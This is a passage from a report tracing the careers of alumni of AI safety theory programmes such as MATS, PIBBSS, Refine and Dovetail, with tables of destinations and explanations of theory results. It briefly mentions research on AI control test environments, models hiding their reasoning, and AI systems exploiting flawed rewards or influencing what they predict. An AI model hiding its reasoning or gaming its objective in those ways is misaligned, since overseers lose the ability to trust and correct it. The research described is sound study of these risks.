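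Other theorists stayed closer to theory for a while. At the first camp, in 2018, Linda Linsefors and three others studied how learning agents behave when their surroundings can predict their choices, a standard problem in decision theory. Their paper did not appear at a major machine learning conference until 2021, so a count taken two years after a camp can miss theoretical work. Linsefors, who has a doctorate in physics, had started the camp and continued to organise it. She also interned at MIRI and joined Refine, a small fellowship for conceptual alignment research. Shimi founded Refine after attending the camp, and two of his three teammates kept working with him on goal-directedness after their camp officially ended.

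Some participants returned to lead their own projects. In 2023 Sohaib Imran joined a conceptual team, led by Robert Kralisch, on AI designs that would be easy to interpret from the start. Two years later Imran moved some way toward experiments, leading a theory-adjacent project that tested whether language models revise their beliefs according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence. The team found that larger models followed the rule more closely. Benjamin Kolb made a similar move between 2024 and 2025. He first worked on designs for agents that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best possible one, then led a team that implemented and tested methods for limiting how hard an AI pursues its objective. Kralisch became one of the camp's organisers, and in late 2024 described himself as an independent alignment researcher who had worked on agent foundations,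 among other subjects.

At least four of the 2025 camp's roughly 32 projects were theoretical or conceptual. AI Safety Camp gives the most detail about the one led by Abram Demski, the agent-foundations mentor from MATS. He gave his four team members a weekly lecture on his research and met each of them separately most weeks. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of a paper setting out his approach. Hsia and a third member, Roman Malov, were still meeting Demski regularly when the camp published its results.

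AI Safety Camp reported that most of the teams behind the fourteen projects in its 2023 edition were still working on them. But it published these results only months after the camp, when teams often intend to continue, and it didn't mention whether anyone had a job or a grant.

These cases can't reliably be used to estimate a theory retention rate. The teams described here had about 25 members, and the camp's own public documents don't record what more than half of them did next. Those who do appear are mostly people who published, returned to the camp or helped run it. Project leads like Demski were also established theorists before they arrived, so their careers can hardly be credited to the camp.

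## Where did fellows from the MATS theory streams go?

Seven MATS alumni can be traced by name from early work in or near theory to what they were doing in 2025 or 2026. All seven found research posts at organisations known for theory, six at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Three have since moved to empirical safety teams and three to policy. The seventh, Jeremy Gillen, was still publishing theory in 2025.

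These seven are a small fraction of the fellows in the MATS theory streams. They have probably done better than most, since their names are public largely because MIRI or ARC hired them. A fellow who went home to teach mathematics would be much harder to find.

### How many fellows are missing?

MATS does not seem to publish lists of fellows by stream, so a fellow's stream usually becomes public only when the fellow or mentor mentions it in a profile, post or paper. Stream sizes are often unknown too, but the average number of fellows per mentor gives a rough estimate.

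MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in summer 2022, or 4.4 fellows per mentor. The following winter it had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, or 3.4 per mentor. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports 60 fellows and 15 mentors for summer 2023, or 4 per mentor. By summer 2024 the average had dropped to a little over two.

*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, a call for applications, lists John Wentworth as a mentor. He is an independent researcher who also mentored Lucius Bushnaq's team at AI Safety Camp. The call for the next winter, *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022), lists Wentworth again, along with Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on a theory of agents with limited computing power. Vivek Hebbar, a former MATS fellow, also mentored that winter and the following summer.

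| Mentor | Cohorts | Estimated fellows | Identified | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Summer 2022, winter 2022–23, summer 2023 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Nate Soares | Winter 2022–23 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Winter 2022–23, summer 2024 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Vivek Hebbar | Winter 2022–23, summer 2023 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Thomas Larsen was in both Wentworth's and Soares's streams, so the table represents about 27 people, of whom 23 are missing. The estimate could easily be off by ten. Neel Nanda had 10 fellows in winter 2023–24, which raises the average, so theory mentors may have had fewer fellows than that average. Some listed mentors took nobody for the main program, including Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who declined to accept fellows after the initial training phase in winter 2022–23. But the table also leaves out mentors such as Andrew Critch and Stuart Armstrong, some of whose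 work is theoretical.

Only Larsen's place in Wentworth's stream is certain. *MATS Program*, an index of the program's posts on the forum LessWrong, includes a project proposal that Larsen wrote with Gillen and someone who posts as "JamesH", so Gillen and JamesH were probably in the same stream. JamesH's later career can't be traced from a username, and there is no good reason to assume that he is James Lucassen, another MATS alumnus discussed below.

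David Matolcsi is the one identified member of Kosoy's stream. In early 2023, near the end of his MATS fellowship with her, he wrote a "mostly critical" review of infra-Bayesianism, her approach to reasoning under uncertainty. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, which listed Kosoy as the only mentor in that area in May 2024, links to the review.

It is too early to tally career outcomes for fellows in the newest theory streams. MATS's *Abram Demski* described Demski's agent-foundations stream in December 2025 but named no fellows. ARC and other groups hosted fellows in the summer 2026 program, which ended in August, and the autumn program began only on 28 September. MATS also expects theory to take longer than experiments, and expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results after the program.

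MATS could probably fill most of these gaps. After releasing its 2024 survey, it said it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up and would share the results. Adding each person's stream to those results would show more about what happens to theorists than another survey would.

### The MIRI group

The best-documented group is five people who worked at MIRI: Hebbar, Gillen, Lucassen, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa. In 2024 Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that he would have been excited for their research in "empirical agent foundations" to continue there. The research had ended by then because MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and had turned to policy and public communication.

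Kidd's label sounds contradictory, since agent foundations is a branch of theory. It suggests that the group studied theoretical questions about agents while paying attention to how real AI systems learn. A respondent to the 2024 MATS survey, who may or may not be one of the five, similarly described their job at MIRI as "prosaic agent foundations". Some of the work at MIRI may therefore already have been theory-adjacent, which would make a later move into experiments a smaller change than it looks.

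Two works by members of the group show their interest in what happens when an AI pursues an imperfect objective too hard.

In 2023 Kwa and Drake Thomas published proofs about choosing options by an imperfect score. Suppose each option has a true value V, and the score is V + X, where X is an error that is independent of V. Now look only at options that score above some threshold t. Their average true value is

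E[ V | V + X > t ].

If the true value V and the error X are both normally distributed, raising the threshold t keeps finding better options. But if X has much heavier tails than V, so that very large errors aren't that rare, the average true value of the selected options falls back to E[V], the average over all options, as t rises. Nearly all the options with extreme scores have them because of extreme errors, so choosing them is no better than choosing at random. An AI that searches very hard for whatever a flawed reward measure scores highly could have the same problem.

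Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, also in LessWrong's index, is about a possible remedy. A soft optimizer chooses a good option rather than the best one it can find. One standard design picks at random from the top fraction q of a set of ordinary options. If a share ε of the whole set would be disastrous, at most ε/q of the top fraction would be. For example, if one option in a million is disastrous and the AI picks from the top 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. An AI like this could have somewhat mistaken goals and still do limited harm, which is roughly how the target gets bigger. It is hard to find a set of ordinary options that is both safe enough and good enough to be useful.

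The five then went in different directions:

- Kwa joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In March 2025 he was the first-listed author of its paper on how long a task AI systems can complete.
- Hebbar joined Redwood Research.
- Lucassen appears to have joined Redwood as well. He is a co-author of a test environment for AI control that Redwood researchers released in December 2025.
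- Barnett stayed at MIRI and moved into technical governance, which studies the technical side of AI rules, such as how one country could check that another is keeping an agreement. In May 2025 he and Aaron Scher published MIRI's research agenda on the subject.
- Gillen continued to publish conceptual work on alignment in 2025, but it is unclear who was paying for it.

Hebbar is hard to classify. His employer, Redwood, mainly produces experiments, but in 2025 he co-wrote a largely conceptual post about when training changes a model's goals. He could count as a theorist if he spent most of his time on questions like that. Without evidence about how he divides his time, "empirical safety team" is the better label.

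MIRI ended a line of research and everyone working on it had to find something else to do, so the group should also not be counted as five separate decisions to leave theory. The case is good evidence that theory jobs can disappear quickly when one organisation changes its plans, but much weaker evidence of how often theorists leave jobs that still exist.

### Thomas Larsen and David Matolcsi

Larsen is the only person known to have been in two of the theory streams. He was in Wentworth's stream in summer 2022 and Soares's the following winter. During this time, according to MATS, he wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety. He continued his MATS research at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. In August 2026 MATS's home page listed him at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose *AI 2027* scenario he co-wrote. He also helps decide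 on grants at the Long-Term Future Fund as a guest manager.

He first moved away from theory when he left MIRI for advocacy, before Kidd lamented the end of the other group's research. Without MATS, he says, he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism "because I liked math", with no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He credits MATS with giving him a much deeper understanding of the problem. So a theory stream may have helped him decide what to work on without making him a long-term theorist. He wrote his account for a page that promotes MATS, so its positive tone is not surprising, but it fits what he did next.

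Matolcsi stayed in theory for longer, though he changed agendas. By his own account, he was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, while also doing a mathematics doctorate at Berkeley. By April 2025 he was working for the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. He was still writing about theory that spring, in a series of posts on the obstacles facing ARC's research.

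Publications can be misleading about who is still a theorist. Those posts came out after Matolcsi had left ARC, so someone who looked only at his 2025 publications might conclude that theory was his job.

Larsen and Matolcsi both ended up in policy, though they took different routes and do very different work there. With only two confirmed cases, this could easily be a coincidence. If the estimate above is about right, at least two dozen others passed through the early theory streams, and nobody has shown where most of them are now.

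### The shard theory stream

Alex Turner's stream is a borderline case. Turner helped develop shard theory, an account of how AI systems might acquire values. According to the theory, training usually gives a system many partial drives, or "shards", rather than one overall goal, and each shard influences behaviour only in some situations.

Turner's first MATS fellows joined in winter 2022–23. One of their projects was theory-adjacent because it tested a theory of values on a small neural network trained to solve mazes. Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues found that the network pursued different goals in different contexts. They also found eleven channels that tracked the location of one goal, and they could partly control where the network went by changing those channels.

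The same group also helped develop activation steering, a way to influence a language model without retraining it. In one example, researchers ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, recorded the difference in its internal activity, and added that difference back while it was writing, which made the output more positive. The method could help test ideas about how models represent values, but it is also useful to people with no interest in shard theory, and it mainly produces experimental results.

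Later cohorts moved further from the theory. The results Turner highlights from them are empirical and include methods for confining a skill to one part of a network, removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and training models without teaching them to hide their reasoning. Someone who joined the stream in 2024 or 2025 should not count as a former theorist, even if the team still has "shard" in its name.

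It is also hard to tell who was in the stream. Turner lists a paper on steering Llama 2, an open language model, among its successes, but the paper's lead author, Nina Panickssery, was officially in Evan Hubinger's stream. Writing a paper with a mentor doesn't prove that someone was that mentor's fellow. Turner confirms that Lisa Thiergart was one of his fellows, but Mini, Grietzer and David Udell are only probable members, based on their papers with him that winter. Including those three, 11 fellows are identifiable, four from the first cohort and seven from later ones. Turner has mentored in seven cohorts, so there were probably at least 20 fellows in total.

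Thiergart, who worked on activation steering, became a research lead at MIRI. In 2024 Kidd listed her and Barnett among the people exploring technical governance there. She is now a senior director at the SL5 task force, which works to protect advanced AI models from theft. SL5 stands for "security level 5", a standard meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. Her job is closer to policy than to the other destinations, though security is a field of its own.

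Udell may have moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University on the mathematics of agency, the third in a series, with about 35 places. Helping to organise the conference doesn't establish Udell's current job, which remains unknown, but it does suggest that he was involved in agent foundations three years after doing experiments at MATS. Someone who took that path would not appear on the list of theory fellows.

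The main evidence on the later fellows is Turner's own list. Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, both from summer 2024, got jobs at Anthropic, and Cloud also became Turner's co-mentor. Luke Marks, from summer 2025, accepted work at Redwood. Several others joined the Anthropic Fellows program, another temporary research position. Turner published the list to attract applicants and describes the people on it as filling "impactful roles", so it is a selection of successes. It gives no subsequent job for four of the seven later fellows he names.

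### Theory in other streams

Some fellows did theory under mentors who were not mainly known for it. Johannes Treutlein was in Hubinger's stream in summer 2022, and later published a theoretical paper with two colleagues and Rubi Hudson, who was also a MATS fellow. The paper is about predictions that influence what they predict, such as a forecast of a bank run that makes customers withdraw their money.

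Forecasters often receive a score designed so that they do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this can fail when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30% plus half of whatever probability the forecaster announces. If she announces 60%, the chance is 60%, so her forecast is accurate. A common scoring rule gives her 1 minus the square of her error, which here averages 0.76. But announcing 100% raises the chance of a run to 80% and her average score to 0.80, even though that forecast is inaccurate.

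An AI trained to predict the world might learn to influence it for the same reason. The paper proves that a scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to an accurate one if there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on them, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

After MATS, Treutlein began a doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Since 2024, according to MATS, he has worked at Anthropic on alignment stress-testing, which looks for ways a company's safety measures could fail. He did not come from one of the four theory streams, so he isn't among the seven, but his career shows that a frontier lab will hire someone with a strong theoretical record, though not necessarily to do theory.

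MATS's list of research from summer 2024 includes Jack Foxabbott's theoretical work on AI agents that reason about each other's beliefs. It also includes theory-adjacent work by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and Jacob Drori on small networks that had learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. The three used an explanation of how the networks worked to prove a minimum accuracy for them. For 45% of the networks they trained, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and checking it was three times faster than testing every possible input. MATS names all four as fellows but does not record their streams or later jobs.

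The 2024 alumni survey also included people who fit this description. One respondent planned to continue graduate school and apply game theory and decision theory to AI safety. Another said that without MATS they would probably have spent some time on agent foundations later. The survey was anonymous, so there is no way to tell whether these people are already on the list or what they are doing now.

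### Where the named fellows ended up

The table lists the seven people from the theory streams or the MIRI group, followed by the members of Turner's stream for whom some later information is available. "Unconfirmed" means the person's MATS stream is not clear from public sources.

| Fellow | Stream and cohort | First known position afterwards | Latest known position | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
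| Thomas Larsen | Wentworth, summer 2022; Soares, winter 2022–23 | MIRI | AI Futures Project (August 2026) | Policy |
| David Matolcsi | Kosoy, winter 2022–23 | ARC | European AI Office (April 2025) | Policy |
| Jeremy Gillen | Probably Wentworth, summer 2022 | MIRI | Publishing theory, employer unclear (2025) | Not traced |
| Peter Barnett | Unconfirmed | MIRI | MIRI, technical governance (May 2025) | Policy |
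| Vivek Hebbar | Unconfirmed | MIRI | Redwood Research (2025) | Empirical safety team |
| Thomas Kwa | Unconfirmed | MIRI | METR (March 2025) | Empirical safety team |
| James Lucassen | Unconfirmed | MIRI | Probably Redwood Research (December 2025) | Empirical safety team |
| Lisa Thiergart | Turner, winter 2022–23 | MIRI | SL5 task force (2026) | Policy |
| David Udell | Probably Turner, winter 2022–23 | Unknown | Organising an agent-foundations conference (December 2025) | Not traced |
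| Alex Cloud | Turner, summer 2024 | Anthropic | Anthropic (2026) | Frontier lab |
| Jacob Goldman-Wetzler | Turner, summer 2024 | Anthropic | Anthropic (2026) | Frontier lab |
| Luke Marks | Turner, summer 2025 | Redwood Research | Redwood Research (2026) | Empirical safety team |

None of the first seven was at a frontier lab at the latest known date. Of the three later Turner fellows with known jobs, two went to a frontier lab. This might be expected, because the later fellows had done the sort of experiments that frontier labs run themselves. When MATS asked its mostly empirical winter 2023–24 cohort which organisations should attend a career fair, its top three choices were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But ten people are too few to show that theorists are less likely to join labs, and Treutlein, who was just outside the group, is a counterexample.

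Three of the first seven went into policy, which is more surprising for people who began with mathematics. MIRI's change of direction partly explains Barnett's move, since he could take up governance without changing employer. MIRI now recruits people specifically for that work, so going there means something quite different for a recent fellow than for one from 2022. Naci Cankaya, for example, a physicist who studied AI hardware at MATS, works there on ways to verify international AI agreements.

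Nobody in the table has left AI safety, but people who leave are the hardest to find, as with the MATS survey and the LinkedIn data. The lack of academics in the table is probably misleading too. At least one survey respondent was doing theory in graduate school in 2024, and a doctoral student with no papers yet is easy to miss.

The estimated 23 missing fellows could greatly change these counts. Public information about the early streams doesn't show how many of them still do theory. Even a quarter would be about six people, twice as many as the table has in either policy or empirical research among the first seven. If none do, theory would look like a short first stage in nearly everyone's career.

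## Where did alumni of smaller theory programs go?

The smaller theory programs have published little about careers, so there is no public record of where most of their alumni went. PIBBSS, the best documented, had 50 fellows in its first three summers and has described what happened to some of them. Refine, a program at the AI safety company Conjecture, reported on all five of its participants, but only a few weeks after the program ended. Dovetail does not appear to have published any career outcomes. The Iliad Fellowship and a seminar called AFFINE only began in 2026, so it is too early to judge their alumni's careers.

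The later jobs of seven PIBBSS alumni are easy to establish. Four work at universities, and at least two of these seem to have had faculty posts before joining PIBBSS. Few of the seven clearly did theoretical alignment research as fellows.

### How many careers did PIBBSS change?

PIBBSS received 121 applications for its first fellowship, in summer 2022, and accepted 20 people. About five came from philosophy, four from physics or the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience or cognitive science, and three from biology. The rest came from economics, chemistry and computational social science. The fellows worked with alignment mentors for 12 weeks on a stipend of $3,000 a month.

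Of the 20 PIBBSS fellows, six had barely come across AI risk before the fellowship, ten knew about it but had no experience of the technical discussions, and four had some technical background. Looking back less than a year later, PIBBSS believed the fellowship had had "a significant counterfactual impact" on 12 of them, meaning that something had changed for them that would not have changed without it.

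That 60% is very different from the 8% conversion rate Arb Research estimated for AI Safety Camp. PIBBSS based its estimate mainly on the fellows' lack of earlier exposure. It said some fellows had changed research direction or taken jobs, but not how many. A neuroscientist who learned a lot about AI risk and then went back to neuroscience could be one of the 12. The organisers also said it was largely too early to tell whether fellows would stay with alignment.

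PIBBSS is more likely than MATS to have changed its fellows' plans. Many MATS fellows were already heading into AI safety, whereas a PIBBSS fellow who had barely heard of AI risk probably would not have worked on it otherwise.

The second fellowship, in 2023, had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Its organisers, Nora and Dusan (2024), thought it had produced more of these transitions than the first and were surprised by the fellows' lasting commitment to AI risk, but they gave no numbers for either claim. According to them, fellows went on to teach university courses on AI safety, join the Astra fellowship, or work at small safety organisations such as Apart. They also listed OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group Epoch among the places where PIBBSS alumni had worked.

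Some 2023 fellows became affiliates, the closest thing to a job at PIBBSS. The role now lasts 6 to 12 months and pays $6,000 to $10,000 a month, so it resembles the MATS extension more than a permanent position.

Nora and Dusan did not match most of these destinations to people, so the theorists' destinations can't be separated from everyone else's. At least six of the 18 did theoretical alignment research, judging by the project descriptions. Cecilia Wood studied agents that can modify their own goals, for example, and Aysja Johnson worked on why agents form some abstractions rather than others.

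Martín Soto worked on updateless decision theory. Imagine a perfectly reliable predictor who tosses a coin. On heads, she asks you for $100. On tails, she gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid her on heads. Before the toss, the average value of a policy of paying is

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

Once you have seen heads, paying only costs you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it sticks to the policy it would have chosen before the toss. Soto looked for an algorithm that would treat mathematical facts the same way, even though an agent can discover those just by thinking. The algorithm had many of the properties Soto wanted but lacked some important ones.

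The organisers considered this work a highlight of the year. But they did not report what Soto, Wood or Johnson did next, so even the most successful theory projects provide no evidence about careers.

The third fellowship, in 2024, was smaller, with 12 fellows, one of them part-time. PIBBSS gave more detail about individuals this time. Agustín Martinez Suñé, a computer scientist, received a postdoctoral offer as a direct result of the fellowship and began setting up an AI safety scholarship program in Argentina. Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research into interpretability. Shaun Raviv used the fellowship to prepare for journalism about AI safety rather than for a research career.

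PIBBSS also reported that "several" fellows had found ways to continue their research at universities or research organisations. It published this account soon after the program, so some of those arrangements may since have fallen through or ended.

### Senior fellows and machine learning

PIBBSS became more academic from 2022 to 2024. In 2022, fellows with little research experience struggled, and the organisers decided to accept fewer people without graduate-level experience. The average 2023 fellow had about three more years of research experience than the average 2022 fellow, and a typical one was finishing a doctorate or already had one. Average seniority rose again in 2024.

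In April 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended three grants to PIBBSS totalling $1,686,290. The grants were to support a summer research fellowship "for academics", according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025).

The research also moved closer to current AI systems, which is a little surprising given the first year's results. About five of the 2022 fellows worked on agent foundations, four on complex systems, and two on digital minds and brain-inspired alignment. These projects made progress most consistently because alignment theorists already share many concepts with decision theorists, physicists and cognitive scientists. For example, a philosopher who studies rational choice can start on a question about AI agents without learning a new set of concepts.

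Fellows who tried to apply their fields to present-day machine learning had a harder time. They had no established way to translate an idea from, say, evolutionary biology into a claim about how a neural network learns. Most of the fellows who managed it already knew some machine learning.

PIBBSS decided to teach fellows more machine learning and interpretability rather than concentrate on theory, because it considered work on advanced machine learning very likely to be critically important and thought theory would help mostly indirectly. By 2024 it was reporting more engagement with present-day systems. In a typical project, Clarke studied sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and found that the features tend to occur together in patterns rather than independently.

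Theory was a smaller part of the fellowship in 2024. Magdalena Wache developed a mathematical account of causality between levels of abstraction, and Mateusz Bagiński analysed basic concepts about minds and agency. A third fellow, Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto, worked on the mathematics of singular learning theory, which is a borderline case.

One of the theory's main formulas approximates a model's free energy, a score that combines how badly the model fits n data points with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better:

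F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + C.

L is the average error at the best parameter settings, while λ and m describe how complex the model is near those settings. With enough data, the terms containing L, λ and m matter far more than C, but if two models have the same values for all three, only C can separate them. Liokumovich worked on C and the smaller terms after it. This work is theory, but it is less clear that it is alignment theory, since the result does not depend on any concern about AI safety.

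Two of the 12 were theorists, or three counting Liokumovich, which is a smaller share than the year before, when at least six of 18 were. Both groups are tiny, and someone else might classify several of the projects differently. But PIBBSS said it wanted a better balance between technical and theoretical work in 2025, so the organisers may have thought theory had become too small a part of the program.

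### What are the 73 placements?

PIBBSS planned a fourth fellowship for summer 2025 but does not appear to have published a retrospective on it. The organisation has since changed its name to Principles of Intelligence. The only overall figure for its alumni is on an undated copy of its home page, where it claims to have 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". The page lists a fellow for winter 2026, so it is probably from late 2025 or later.

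The claim has no denominator and no definition of "placed". Fifty people did the fellowship from 2022 to 2024, and the organisation says its current cohorts have about 20 fellows, so roughly 70 people had probably done it by the end of 2025. The 73 counted as placed either include people from other programs, such as affiliates, or include nearly every fellow.

If the list includes universities, nearly every fellow might count, because a doctoral student who spent a summer at PIBBSS and then returned to the same doctorate is at a university. It is hard to learn anything about retention from the figure without knowing whether the organisation counts such people and whether they have to be working on AI safety. Clay's 31 PIBBSS profiles don't help, because he published no separate outcomes for them.

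The home page is more useful for its testimonials, which give the positions of six alumni. With Liokumovich, they make up the seven whose later jobs are known:

| Fellow | Year at PIBBSS | Before PIBBSS | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Herrmann | 2022 | Unclear | Assistant professor of philosophy, University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill |
| Gabriel Weil | 2023 | Assistant professor of law | Assistant professor of law, Touro University; also at the Institute for Law & AI |
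| Eleni Angelou | 2023 | Unclear | Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, winter 2026 |
| Agustín Martinez Suñé | 2024 | Doctorate in computer science | Postdoctoral researcher, University of Oxford |
| Yevgeny Liokumovich | 2024 | Probably the same post as now | Assistant professor, University of Toronto |
| Jan Kirchner | Unclear | Neuroscience | Researcher at Anthropic |
| Joel Christoph | Unclear | Unclear | Founder of 10Billion.org |

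Under this report's categories, four of them would be in academia, one in policy and one at a frontier lab. Christoph has founded an organisation, but it is unclear whether it works on AI safety.

The organisation chose six of these people to advertise its programs, so they are presumably among its successes. They are also weak evidence about theorists, because theoretical alignment research wasn't the main thing three of them did at PIBBSS. Weil worked on using legal liability to make AI companies bear the cost of the risks they create. Angelou studied how well people can steer language models with prompts, and the problems of studying such models at all. Martinez Suñé combined language models with automated planning to get measurable safety guarantees. All three may have had successful fellowships, but they can't be counted as having stayed in theoretical alignment research or left it.

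Bagiński worked on theory as a fellow and was still involved in it almost two years after the fellowship, as a mentor at AFFINE, the alignment theory seminar, in 2026. The mentoring lasted a month, so it doesn't show who paid Bagiński for the rest of the year.

### Refine's five participants

Refine had a narrower purpose than PIBBSS. Adam Shimi, the AI Safety Camp alumnus, ran it at Conjecture in 2022 to produce conceptual researchers whose agendas differed radically from existing ones. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* compares the program to a startup incubator because it was supposed to help participants develop their own ideas. Participants did not join a mentor's project.

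Shimi reported the participants' outcomes in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), a few weeks after the program ended. Two of the five were pursuing their own research ideas, though these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping other people enter or work in the field), and the last felt they needed more skills before working on alignment directly.

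Shimi scored this as zero out of five by the standard he had set. That standard is very demanding, since few researchers start a radically new agenda within months of entering a field. Two of the five, and perhaps a third, had still carried on with research of their own. Some participants were already working on alignment before they arrived, so Refine didn't bring all of them into the field.

Shimi thought he had recruited from too narrow a group. Refine had advertised mainly in online effective altruist and rationalist communities, where many people interested in AI safety already spend time, so it was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. He also thought that every participant still had to improve in at least one trait independent researchers need, such as generating their own ideas or tolerating the insecurity of the work.

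Refine did better on other measures. Its participants together published about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the program. Shimi expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions eventually. Conjecture later judged Refine more successful as field-building than as research. Refine never ran a second cohort, partly because Shimi believed MATS was doing a great job of training conceptual researchers and partly because he wanted to return to his own research.

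Conjecture did not name the participants when it listed these outcomes, and a few weeks is too short to say much about a career. Other sources identify one participant as Linda Linsefors, who helped start AI Safety Camp. In 2026, more than three years later, she was a mentor at AFFINE, like Bagiński, so at least one of the five was still helping to train alignment researchers. But she had been active in the field since at least 2018 and would probably have stayed without Refine.

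### Dovetail and the time it takes to do theory

Dovetail is an agent foundations group led by Alex Altair, an independent researcher. It ran its first fellowship over the winter of 2024–25 on a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Altair received 14 applications and accepted three people, and a fourth joined from a project he had led at AI Safety Camp. He paid them $25 an hour and let them choose how much to work. By mid-February they had worked about 1,000 hours in total, or roughly six weeks of full-time work each.

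All four fellows initially stayed in the fellowship because Altair extended it by four months. He had found that newcomers needed about three months to learn the background. In that time the fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two posts setting out their own ideas, but no papers. Altair thought Dovetail did not yet have results that deserved a paper, though he also wondered whether a more skilled leader could have reached such results faster.

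Publication counts can be misleading when used to judge a theory program. An empirical team can train a small model, run an experiment and write it up in three months, even if the hypothesis is wrong. A fellow who has spent three months learning agent foundations may have nothing to publish, and would then fail Arb's first-publication test. The test can't distinguish a fellow who has left the field from one who is halfway through a proof.

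Altair's retrospective does not cover what the fellows planned to do after the extension. An undated version of Dovetail's website lists two junior researchers who were still students. Dalcy Ku, who wrote posts during the first fellowship, was an undergraduate at Harvard, and Daniel C was doing a master's in applied mathematics at Imperial College London. If they stay at university for a few more years, they may just be finishing their education.

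The founder's own career is easier to follow. Altair was a fellow at both MIRI and MATS and has gone on to lead a group that does agent foundations, so he is a clear example of someone who went through larger programs and stayed in theory. It is unclear from his biography whether his MIRI fellowship was part of its summer fellows program, so his case can't be used as evidence of what became of MIRI's summer fellows.

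Dovetail has grown since then. It received money from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and in 2025 it invited applications for a 10-week fellowship that could turn into a full-time year. It planned to have four to six people in addition to its two leaders. As that cohort finished, its members gave talks on their projects. Santiago Cifuentes, for instance, presented extensions of a result that capable agents must contain some kind of model of the world. Dovetail took applications for another cohort until May 2026, and does not seem to have published what any of its fellows did next.

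### Programs that are too recent to judge

AFFINE held its first seminar in 2026. Thirty participants spent a month together, with instructions to think about the hardest parts of alignment and not to worry about producing anything. The organisers believed that the usual pressure to publish within a few months pushes promising newcomers from foundational problems towards easier ones.

A month after AFFINE's seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and they were still in contact with about seven people they had met there. These answers are encouraging, but they describe how participants felt about a month that had only recently ended. AFFINE has not reported any job outcomes, and it is too early to expect any.

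Several AFFINE participants wanted to work on governance or public communication from the start. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar but later decided it was an advantage, because these participants gained a deeper understanding of the problem they would be explaining to others. Any later study of AFFINE would need data on what participants intended to do when they arrived. Otherwise, if some of this group are working in policy in 2028, researchers could mistake them for theorists who changed direction.

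Iliad, which runs conferences and courses on the mathematics of alignment, is also new to fellowships. Its first cohort, which Udell and colleagues announced as a collaboration with Principles of Intelligence, ran from June to August 2026. A second began on 7 September and will continue until December. Iliad has since opened three more, all due to start before the end of the year (Iliad, 2026). If it fills them all, five cohorts will have started within about seven months. Applied mathematicians could soon make up a much larger share of theory program alumni, but as of early October the first cohort had finished only about a month earlier.

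Principles of Intelligence and Iliad have also organised a six-week residency for mathematicians and other quantitative researchers. Unusually, they set a target in advance for what residents would do afterwards. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, residents should win philanthropic funding to start research groups or support other projects. This would be fairly easy to check, since funders often publish their grants. But it measures early success, and someone who wins a six-month grant may not still be doing the work in two years.

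### Does an academic post make a difference?

The two professors, Weil and Liokumovich, could change what they worked on without changing jobs. Weil, already an assistant professor when he came to PIBBSS, used the fellowship to write a paper on how courts could hold AI companies liable for catastrophic risks. He has kept his university post and taken on a role at an AI law institute. Liokumovich had found a way to apply his mathematics to interpretability, and according to PIBBSS he might supervise doctoral students in AI safety. If he does, one fellowship could eventually lead to several new researchers.

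People without a secure post have to keep finding new sources of income. The fellowship led to a postdoctoral position for Martinez Suñé, who had a doctorate, but participants in Refine or Dovetail were more likely to need another grant or an extension. This may have led them to leave theory more often than people with secure posts, such as mathematics professors, who can work on a proof for three years and still get paid.

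An academic post has drawbacks too. In 2022 PIBBSS found that some fellows had less time for their projects because of outside commitments, and that academic incentives could influence their choice of topic. Fellows also tended to save their ideas for a formal paper when a quick post would have let other alignment researchers respond sooner. The organisers decided to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives, but they later recruited more senior academics, who would usually have more outside commitments. The benefits of experience may have outweighed the problem, or the reports that fellows had to submit from 2023 may have reduced it.

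These cases are not enough to measure the effect of having a university post. None of the programs has published outcomes separately for people with and without one, and the two groups differ in other ways. Refine recruited mainly from communities already concerned about AI, while PIBBSS looked for people in other sciences. Altair turned down some applicants to Dovetail because they were too advanced for him to help. If PIBBSS alumni turn out to have steadier careers, it may be because they were older and had doctorates rather than because a university employed them.

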